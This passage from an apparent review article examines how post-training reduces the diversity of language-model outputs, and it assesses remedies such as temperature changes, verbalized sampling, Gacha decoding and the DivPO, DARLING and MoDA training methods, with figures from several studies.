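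This evidence about tuning is more direct than the Hivemind study's because it comes from following the same models through training. However, the Allen Institute tuned both families, so they may have converged partly because it used similar data for both. The base models needed worked examples in the prompt, so the researchers did not compare them directly with the later stages. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* also gives the 100 Hivemind requests to these two families at each stage of post-training, but that experiment measures how similar one model's answers are to each other, not to the other family's answers.

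### Simulated populations

Some researchers use models in place of human subjects in surveys and psychology experiments. This works only if the simulated people differ from one another as real people do. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested five pairs of models with seven billion parameters each. In each pair, one model had gone through preference training, or more of it than the other.

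In the first task, 150 simulated people each named a colour twice for 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The score for a word is

d = average over people of | D_own − D_others | / √2

D_own is the distance between one person's two colours, and D_others is the average distance between colours chosen by different people. If individuals have their own lasting associations, D_own is much smaller than D_others and the score is high. Real people scored 15.82 on average, and every model scored far lower. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5. If that estimate is in the same units, it is about 3 per cent of the human score, so most of the gap between models and people existed without preference training.

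The score can also rise by chance alone. Even if everyone chose from the same wide range of colours, one person's two choices would sometimes be close together and sometimes far apart, and both cases add to d. This may be why putting random or scrambled text before the question increased variety more than describing a particular person did.

In the second task, people and language models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each thing. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models scored far lower, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Preference training lowered the probability by about 0.08, a larger effect relative to the human figures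 than in the colour task. The Gemma models were a partial exception in both tasks.

The pairing controls for pretraining in most cases, but not for all other differences. In two of the five pairs, different organisations tuned the two models, so the SFT data probably differed as well.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base models with their tuned versions. Each model answered 59 survey questions in its own words, and the researchers measured how much the answers overlapped using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct words two answers share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

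| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.076 | 0.368 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.089 | 0.243 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.087 | 0.274 |

This isolates the effect of post-training as a whole, which is large. But the test used only the first 25 words of each answer, so a stock opening phrase would strongly affect the result. For multiple-choice surveys, Skobelev and colleagues reversed the loss, bringing tuned models to human levels of variety by training them on several thousand real answers.

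### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Character names make repetition in fiction easy to count. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, about as often as if the model had chosen evenly among 14 names. When the researchers banned the most overused names, the models began to repeat other names instead, and the share of names that appear in civil registers fell by more than half.

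The most common names differed by model and language. Gemma, for example, is known for using Elara, and several other models for using Elias. The models therefore seem to draw on a shared pool of names, though they don't all use the same one most often.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the source of the names and settings that language models repeat in their stories. They gave simple requests such as "Write a story" to four small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute, and collected 20,000 stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51 per cent of them and the name Elias in 26.5 per cent. More than half of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and "Mara", appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories, but that figure is inflated because the researchers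 chose the words for how often the stories used them. That choice can't explain why Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data for Olmo 3. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining text. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (just under 4 per cent) contained at least one of them. The share was 3.0 per cent in the SFT data, 8.0 per cent among the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data.

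The evidence does not trace the pattern from end to end, although Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe it that way. Hamilton and Mimno found the stories by matching words, and did not retrain a model without them to see whether Elias disappeared. They also counted only the preferred answers, but DPO would favour lighthouses directly only if they were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

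It is also unclear how 4 per cent of the stories came to dominate the output. Many of the other stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid these and write harmless, generic stories instead, though they did not test this. Other models wrote many of Olmo 3's training answers, so the names may also have come from those models.

### Experiments with human writers

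People can reject or rewrite a model's suggestions, so similar suggestions need not lead to similar writing. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this with models that are now long out of date. Their 38 hired writers produced 300 essays of roughly 300 to 400 words on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model GPT-3 and one with suggestions from text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF. When writers had a model to use, they asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted about 70 per cent. Each model contributed roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

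| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in key points with other essays on the topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

Essays written with text-davinci-003 overlapped with one another about 8 per cent more than essays written alone, while essays written with GPT-3 did not differ significantly from those written alone. The significance test for overlap treats the essays as independent, although each essay's score depends on the nine others on its topic. A different test, on the distinct key points, is less affected by this problem and also found a significant loss.

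The tuned model's suggestions were more similar to one another than GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11). The points writers contributed themselves were about equally varied with either model, so the extra similarity came mainly from the tuned model's text rather than from a change in how people wrote. Both groups had a model's help, so sharing a tool can't explain the difference. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about tuning, though the tuned model, text-davinci-003, was also newer than GPT-3 and its pretraining may have differed.

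In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, one could request a single story idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used GPT-4. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 per cent and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0 per cent, and the least creative writers gained most.

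The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 with up to five. These increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of the range of scores among people who wrote alone. That range depends on the two most extreme stories, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Doshi and Hauser's experiment had no group that used an untuned model, so it shows the effect of getting ideas from GPT-4, not the effect of tuning. Writing tools can make people's writing less varied even without RLHF. Padmakumar and He cite a 2020 study in which predictive keyboards led people to write shorter image captions with fewer rare words.

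Later research supports the general concern, with some exceptions. Skobelev and colleagues describe an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) in which ChatGPT users produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than users of another creativity tool, but their ideas differed less from person to person. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analysed 6,875 essays in five conditions. AI assistance improved quality and made the essays more alike in some respects, but the number of perspectives considered varied more from essay to essay. AI assistance also reduced variety in depth of argument, but increased it when the same model was given more specific instructions. The study did not observe students in extended conversations with a model.

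These experiments differ too much to be exact replications. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) varies the number of assistants, comparing writers who have no AI, one general assistant or two with different roles. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) varies the stage at which a person contributes to a story that AI mostly writes. It notes that most earlier studies left a person in charge and used AI for suggestions. To separate the effect of tuning from the effect of sharing a tool, researchers could give writers suggestions from the base and tuned versions of one open model, such as Olmo 3.

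## Restoring variety through prompts, sampling and training pairs

Users of a commercial model can reword their prompts and sometimes change the sampling settings, but they can't retrain the model. Developers can also change what preference training rewards.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature does little good once one answer holds nearly all the probability. In an earlier example, training with a small β left Luna with 97 per cent of the probability and the four other cat names with 3 per cent between them. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 100,000 unsuitable tokens, which share 0.01 per cent equally. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

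| Temperature | Luna | Four other names | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 79.7% | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 7.5% | 70.5% |

At a temperature of 1.5, Luna still dominates, and one reply in twelve is nonsense. At 2, even the other good names become less likely, because there are so many unsuitable tokens. The problem is worse in longer texts. If every token carried the same 8.1 per cent risk, only about 18 per cent of 20-token sentences would contain no unsuitable token.

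In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified case and found that a model's coverage of good text often rises at first as temperature increases, then falls below its starting level. They conclude that a higher temperature helps only if training has already given the alternatives enough probability, and they propose loss functions that give them that probability.

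Tests on real models support this. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model matched the entropy of its training text at a temperature of about 1.9, but the text it produced was worse. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), raising the temperature changed novelty scores little for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, but increased them more for several smaller or less heavily tuned models.

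Sampling rules that drop unlikely tokens filter out nonsense, but they can also remove alternatives. Min-p sampling with a threshold of 0.1 keeps only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In the example, at a temperature of 1, only Luna remains.

### Sampling only where it is safe

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, switch between greedy decoding and high-temperature sampling from token to token, because a story can open in many ways but a step in a sum usually has one right number. They define the risk at each point as the expected loss of accuracy if the program draws the next token at random and then continues greedily. In one problem about the cost of football gear, drawing 30 instead of 20 as the price of the boots changed the final answer from the correct 115 to 105.

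They labelled risky points by taking problems that the model had solved with greedy decoding, replacing single tokens with likely alternatives and checking whether the final answer was still right. They then trained a small classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal state. On three sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave a better combination of accuracy and variety with the classifier than with min-p alone, mainly at higher temperatures. Variety was measured by counting runs of words in correct answers, which doesn't show whether the model found different methods. Training the classifier also requires answers that a program can check, which stories don't have.

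For prose, *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) separates planning from writing. The model samples a short plan at a high temperature, then writes the text at a lower one. When the researchers used this method to generate comments on news articles, the comments were more coherent at each level of variety.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues developed verbalized sampling as a remedy for the narrowing that they attribute to typicality bias. It changes the request and leaves the sampling settings alone:

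1. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee.
2. The model writes the jokes and a number beside each.
3. The user or a program draws one joke according to those numbers, or keeps the whole set.

In the paper's example, the five jokes have probabilities of 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07. These add up to 0.62, so a program has to rescale them before drawing a joke at random, which gives the first joke a 29 per cent chance. The model writes the numbers as text, and they may not match its probabilities of producing those jokes if asked for just one.

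The researchers' explanation is that a narrowed model has a most likely reply to each kind of request. When the request is for one joke, that reply is a single joke, but when the request is for a distribution, it is a set that covers a range. As evidence, they report that when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a distribution over US states, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for one state, the model kept naming a few, such as California and Texas.

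For creative writing, they collected 30 answers per prompt with each method, asking for five at a time in the list and verbalized conditions. The table gives the average embedding distance as a percentage and people's ratings of how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Direct prompt | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
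| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of direct prompting. But asking for a plain list without probabilities achieved 59 to 89 per cent of the same gain by the distance measure. People also saw little difference between the two methods for jokes, but they rated poems and stories from verbalized sampling as more varied, so the probabilities may help more with longer texts.

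Both methods lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, which also gained more variety. Asking the model to reason before giving its answers and probabilities produced the most variety in all three tasks and also improved quality in larger models. A user can also ask for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.1, and a lower threshold gives more variety.

The researchers tested how much of the base model's variety the method recovers by having the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems. The base model scored 45.4 for diversity. After DPO, the model scored 10.8 with direct prompting, or 24 per cent of the base model's score, and about 30 with verbalized sampling, or 67 per cent. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the lost diversity. This comparison covers only one model family and one task.

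### Lists, probabilities and dice

Other studies find less advantage in asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked simple questions with many correct answers and measured the share of those answers that a model listed. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent from a plain request and 87 per cent when asked for probabilities as well. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92 and 94 per cent. The original verbalized-sampling prompt did slightly better than a plain request in the same format for GPT-4o and clearly better for Llama, but for both models it covered less than the best plain request.

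Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, far more than earlier studies. However, in *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests random draws from distributions, asking for a list consistently helped Olmo 3 7B but usually hurt Llama 3.2 1B, probably because the small model repeated values or drifted outside the permitted range.

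Geng and colleagues propose leaving the random choices to a random number generator. For a story, the model first names the decisions to make, such as setting and narrator. It lists options for the first decision, the generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision based on that choice. If the setting is ancient Rome, the model might then list gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate, which a general list of plots might never include. Once the generator has made every choice, the model writes the story.

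With 256 answers per chat prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, this method gave 7.1 times the variety of direct prompting. The researchers counted only answers that reached 95 per cent of direct prompting's average quality. About 55 answers from this method were as varied as 256 from plain lists. But each answer takes many more steps to produce, so the method reduces computing by less than it reduces the number of answers needed. In a smaller test, the model picked from its own lists without the generator. The effective number of different answers to chat prompts fell from 10.6 to 5.3 because the model favoured options near the middle.

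Across five Qwen 3.5 models tested on chat and image prompts, the method also produced more variety with models that followed instructions better, while direct prompting produced less. The method gave varied answers even with greedy decoding, in which the model itself adds no randomness. Post-training can therefore make a model's default answers less varied while improving its ability to follow instructions, the skill users need to get more varied answers.

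### Choosing rare good answers as training pairs

A user who asks once in plain words still gets the default answer. To change that default, developers have to change the training. Diversity-preserving SFT, the reward changes in MARA and the separate entropy weight in Soft Preference Learning all do this. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only the training pairs.

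For each prompt, the model writes a set of answers and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) instead uses a threshold ρ to form a pool of good answers and a pool of bad ones. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ρ is 30 per cent, answers above 0.7 are good and answers below 0.3 are bad. DivPO then trains the model to prefer the rarest good answer to the most common bad one. For example, if the name Luna scores 1 and Pepper, the rarest good answer, scores 0.9, DPO would reinforce Luna and DivPO would reinforce Pepper. Rarity can be measured by the answer's probability under the model, by how infrequent its words are, or by an AI judge.

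In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent people, giving each a first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. The original model named more than a tenth of them Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each model and counted the unique values in the valid outputs.

| Model | Unique values | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO during generation | 8.5% | 99.99% |
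| DivPO during generation | 54.1% | 99.8% |

"During generation" means the model kept writing new answers to train on. The gain over DPO was 45.6 percentage points, which the paper describes as 45.6 per cent. DivPO produced more than six times as many unique values, with almost no loss of valid outputs and a similar reward score.

The gains were smaller in stories. When models listed five keywords for a story title, DivPO with ρ at 30 per cent gave 74.6 per cent more variety than DPO, with a reward score 6.4 per cent lower. The researchers then had the original Llama model turn each set of keywords into a paragraph. The paragraphs based on DivPO's keywords had only 15 per cent more unique words than those based on DPO's, with a reward score 2 per cent lower. With ρ at 50 per cent, they had 30 per cent more unique words and a reward score about 7 per cent lower. Developers can therefore choose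 how much reward to trade for variety, but some of the variety in the keywords is lost when a model without this training writes the text.

### Rewarding quality and variety together

DivPO uses variety only to choose training pairs, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, include it in the reward for reinforcement learning. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a classifier trained on human judgements to identify which of them mean essentially the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity, which is the share of the other answers that differ from it.

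Suppose the model writes four jokes about programming, two of which use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the remaining jokes each have a diversity of 1. Multiplying quality by diversity gives a bug joke with a quality score of 0.9 a result of 0.6, less than the 0.8 for an unusual joke with a quality score of 0.8. An unusual answer with a quality score of 0 still gets 0. However, as with inverse probability scaling, adding a constant to every quality score changes the results.

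The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat prompts. The table gives their win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o, and the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts.

| | 8B, win rate | 8B, distinct answers | 70B, win rate | 70B, distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
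| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | not tested | not tested |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING beat GRPO on both counts, possibly because a model that tries more kinds of answer during training finds more good ones. The variety scores probably overstate its variety, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's. One of the paper's examples also suggests a drawback that the win rates don't measure. A user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards, it named Fossil, Bellroy (twice) and Coach, but added several lines of reasons each time.

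### A separate mode for varied answers

Some questions need only one answer, such as the date of Einstein's birthday. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore trains a model to give varied answers only when the prompt contains a numbered role. The method, MoDA, works in four steps:

1. The program puts the same request to the model six times, each time with a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
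2. A reward model scores each answer and compares it with a threshold based on five answers from the original model to the same prompt.
3. Every answer earns a reward for quality, but only those that reach the threshold also earn a bonus for their embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. The program subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting.
4. GRPO updates the one set of weights that all the roles share.

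The roles have no personalities at the start. Because a role gets a higher reward when its answer differs from the other roles' answers, the model learns to treat the role numbers as cues for different kinds of answer. A user who leaves the number out gets the standard mode.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way. Across their open-ended tests, the average embedding distance between its answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for a DivPO version, and the effective number of different answers was 4.4, compared with 2.86. Its average accuracy on seven general tests, such as school arithmetic and factual questions, was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's and 7.0 points higher than the DivPO version's.

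Training rewarded embedding distance directly, so counting the different answers is a useful check. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. The general tests show that the training did not damage other abilities, but they don't measure the quality of the varied answers.

### Whether prompting is enough

Researchers disagree about whether prompts can repair the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Jiang and colleagues also call for changes in training, after min-p sampling left answers to their open-ended requests nearly as similar as before. But the results with verbalized sampling suggest that prompts can help, as does a test by Schaeffer and colleagues in which simple rewordings made answers more varied.

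The evidence against prompting is narrower than the conclusions drawn from it. Karouzos and colleagues based their conclusions on removing Think's written reasoning, and did not try rewording the requests or asking for lists. Schaeffer and colleagues object to the min-p result on similar grounds, since the failure of one sampling rule is little evidence about other methods. They add that a reanalysis of people's ratings from the original min-p study showed no gain in variety over ordinary sampling.

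The evidence for prompting also has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. With these two prompts, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that an AI labeller could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that the labeller could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. The clearest gains were in embedding measures, which also respond to changes in wording, and the researchers did not test whether the prompts affected quality.

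*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) avoids the problem of counting ideas by using puzzles with two to six known solutions. Hou and Tang tested six open models, which usually kept returning the same solution. On puzzles with six solutions, three of the models gave the rarest one in only 4 to 10 per cent of attempts. These models could still produce the rare solutions, because when extra clues ruled out the others, they found the remaining one at least 95 per cent of the time on average.

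The usual answer was often the first one that an orderly search would find, for example by starting with the item that has the fewest options left. Shuffling the puzzle's presentation before each attempt therefore spread the answers more evenly. On a scale where 100 per cent means all solutions are equally common, shuffling raised the spread by 28 to 43 points, while asking for a random choice changed it by at most 3. Verbalized sampling also helped, but by 23 to 24 points less than shuffling in the three models compared. Shuffling didn't help with scheduling meetings, because most models chose the earliest free time however the researchers arranged the text.

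These puzzles show that models can still produce answers they rarely give, but the extra clues also make a puzzle easier. The researchers could not test base models, so the results don't show how much of the preference for one solution came from tuning.

The two sides mostly measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues gave a model the same request many times and compared its default answers with the base model's. Hou and Tang measured which answers a model can still reach when the request changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues compared a tuned model's answers under different wordings. A model's narrow default can come from its weights, as Karouzos and colleagues say, while a better prompt can still elicit many other answers.

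The poem test on Tülu 3 comes closest to addressing the two questions together, because it compares a prompt's effect with the base model's variety. Even with verbalized sampling, the tuned model lacked a third of that variety. The missing third may have included both bad poems and good ones that the tuned model no longer produces. Researchers could check by asking an open model for long lists at each stage of training and counting the distinct ideas that meet a fixed standard of quality.
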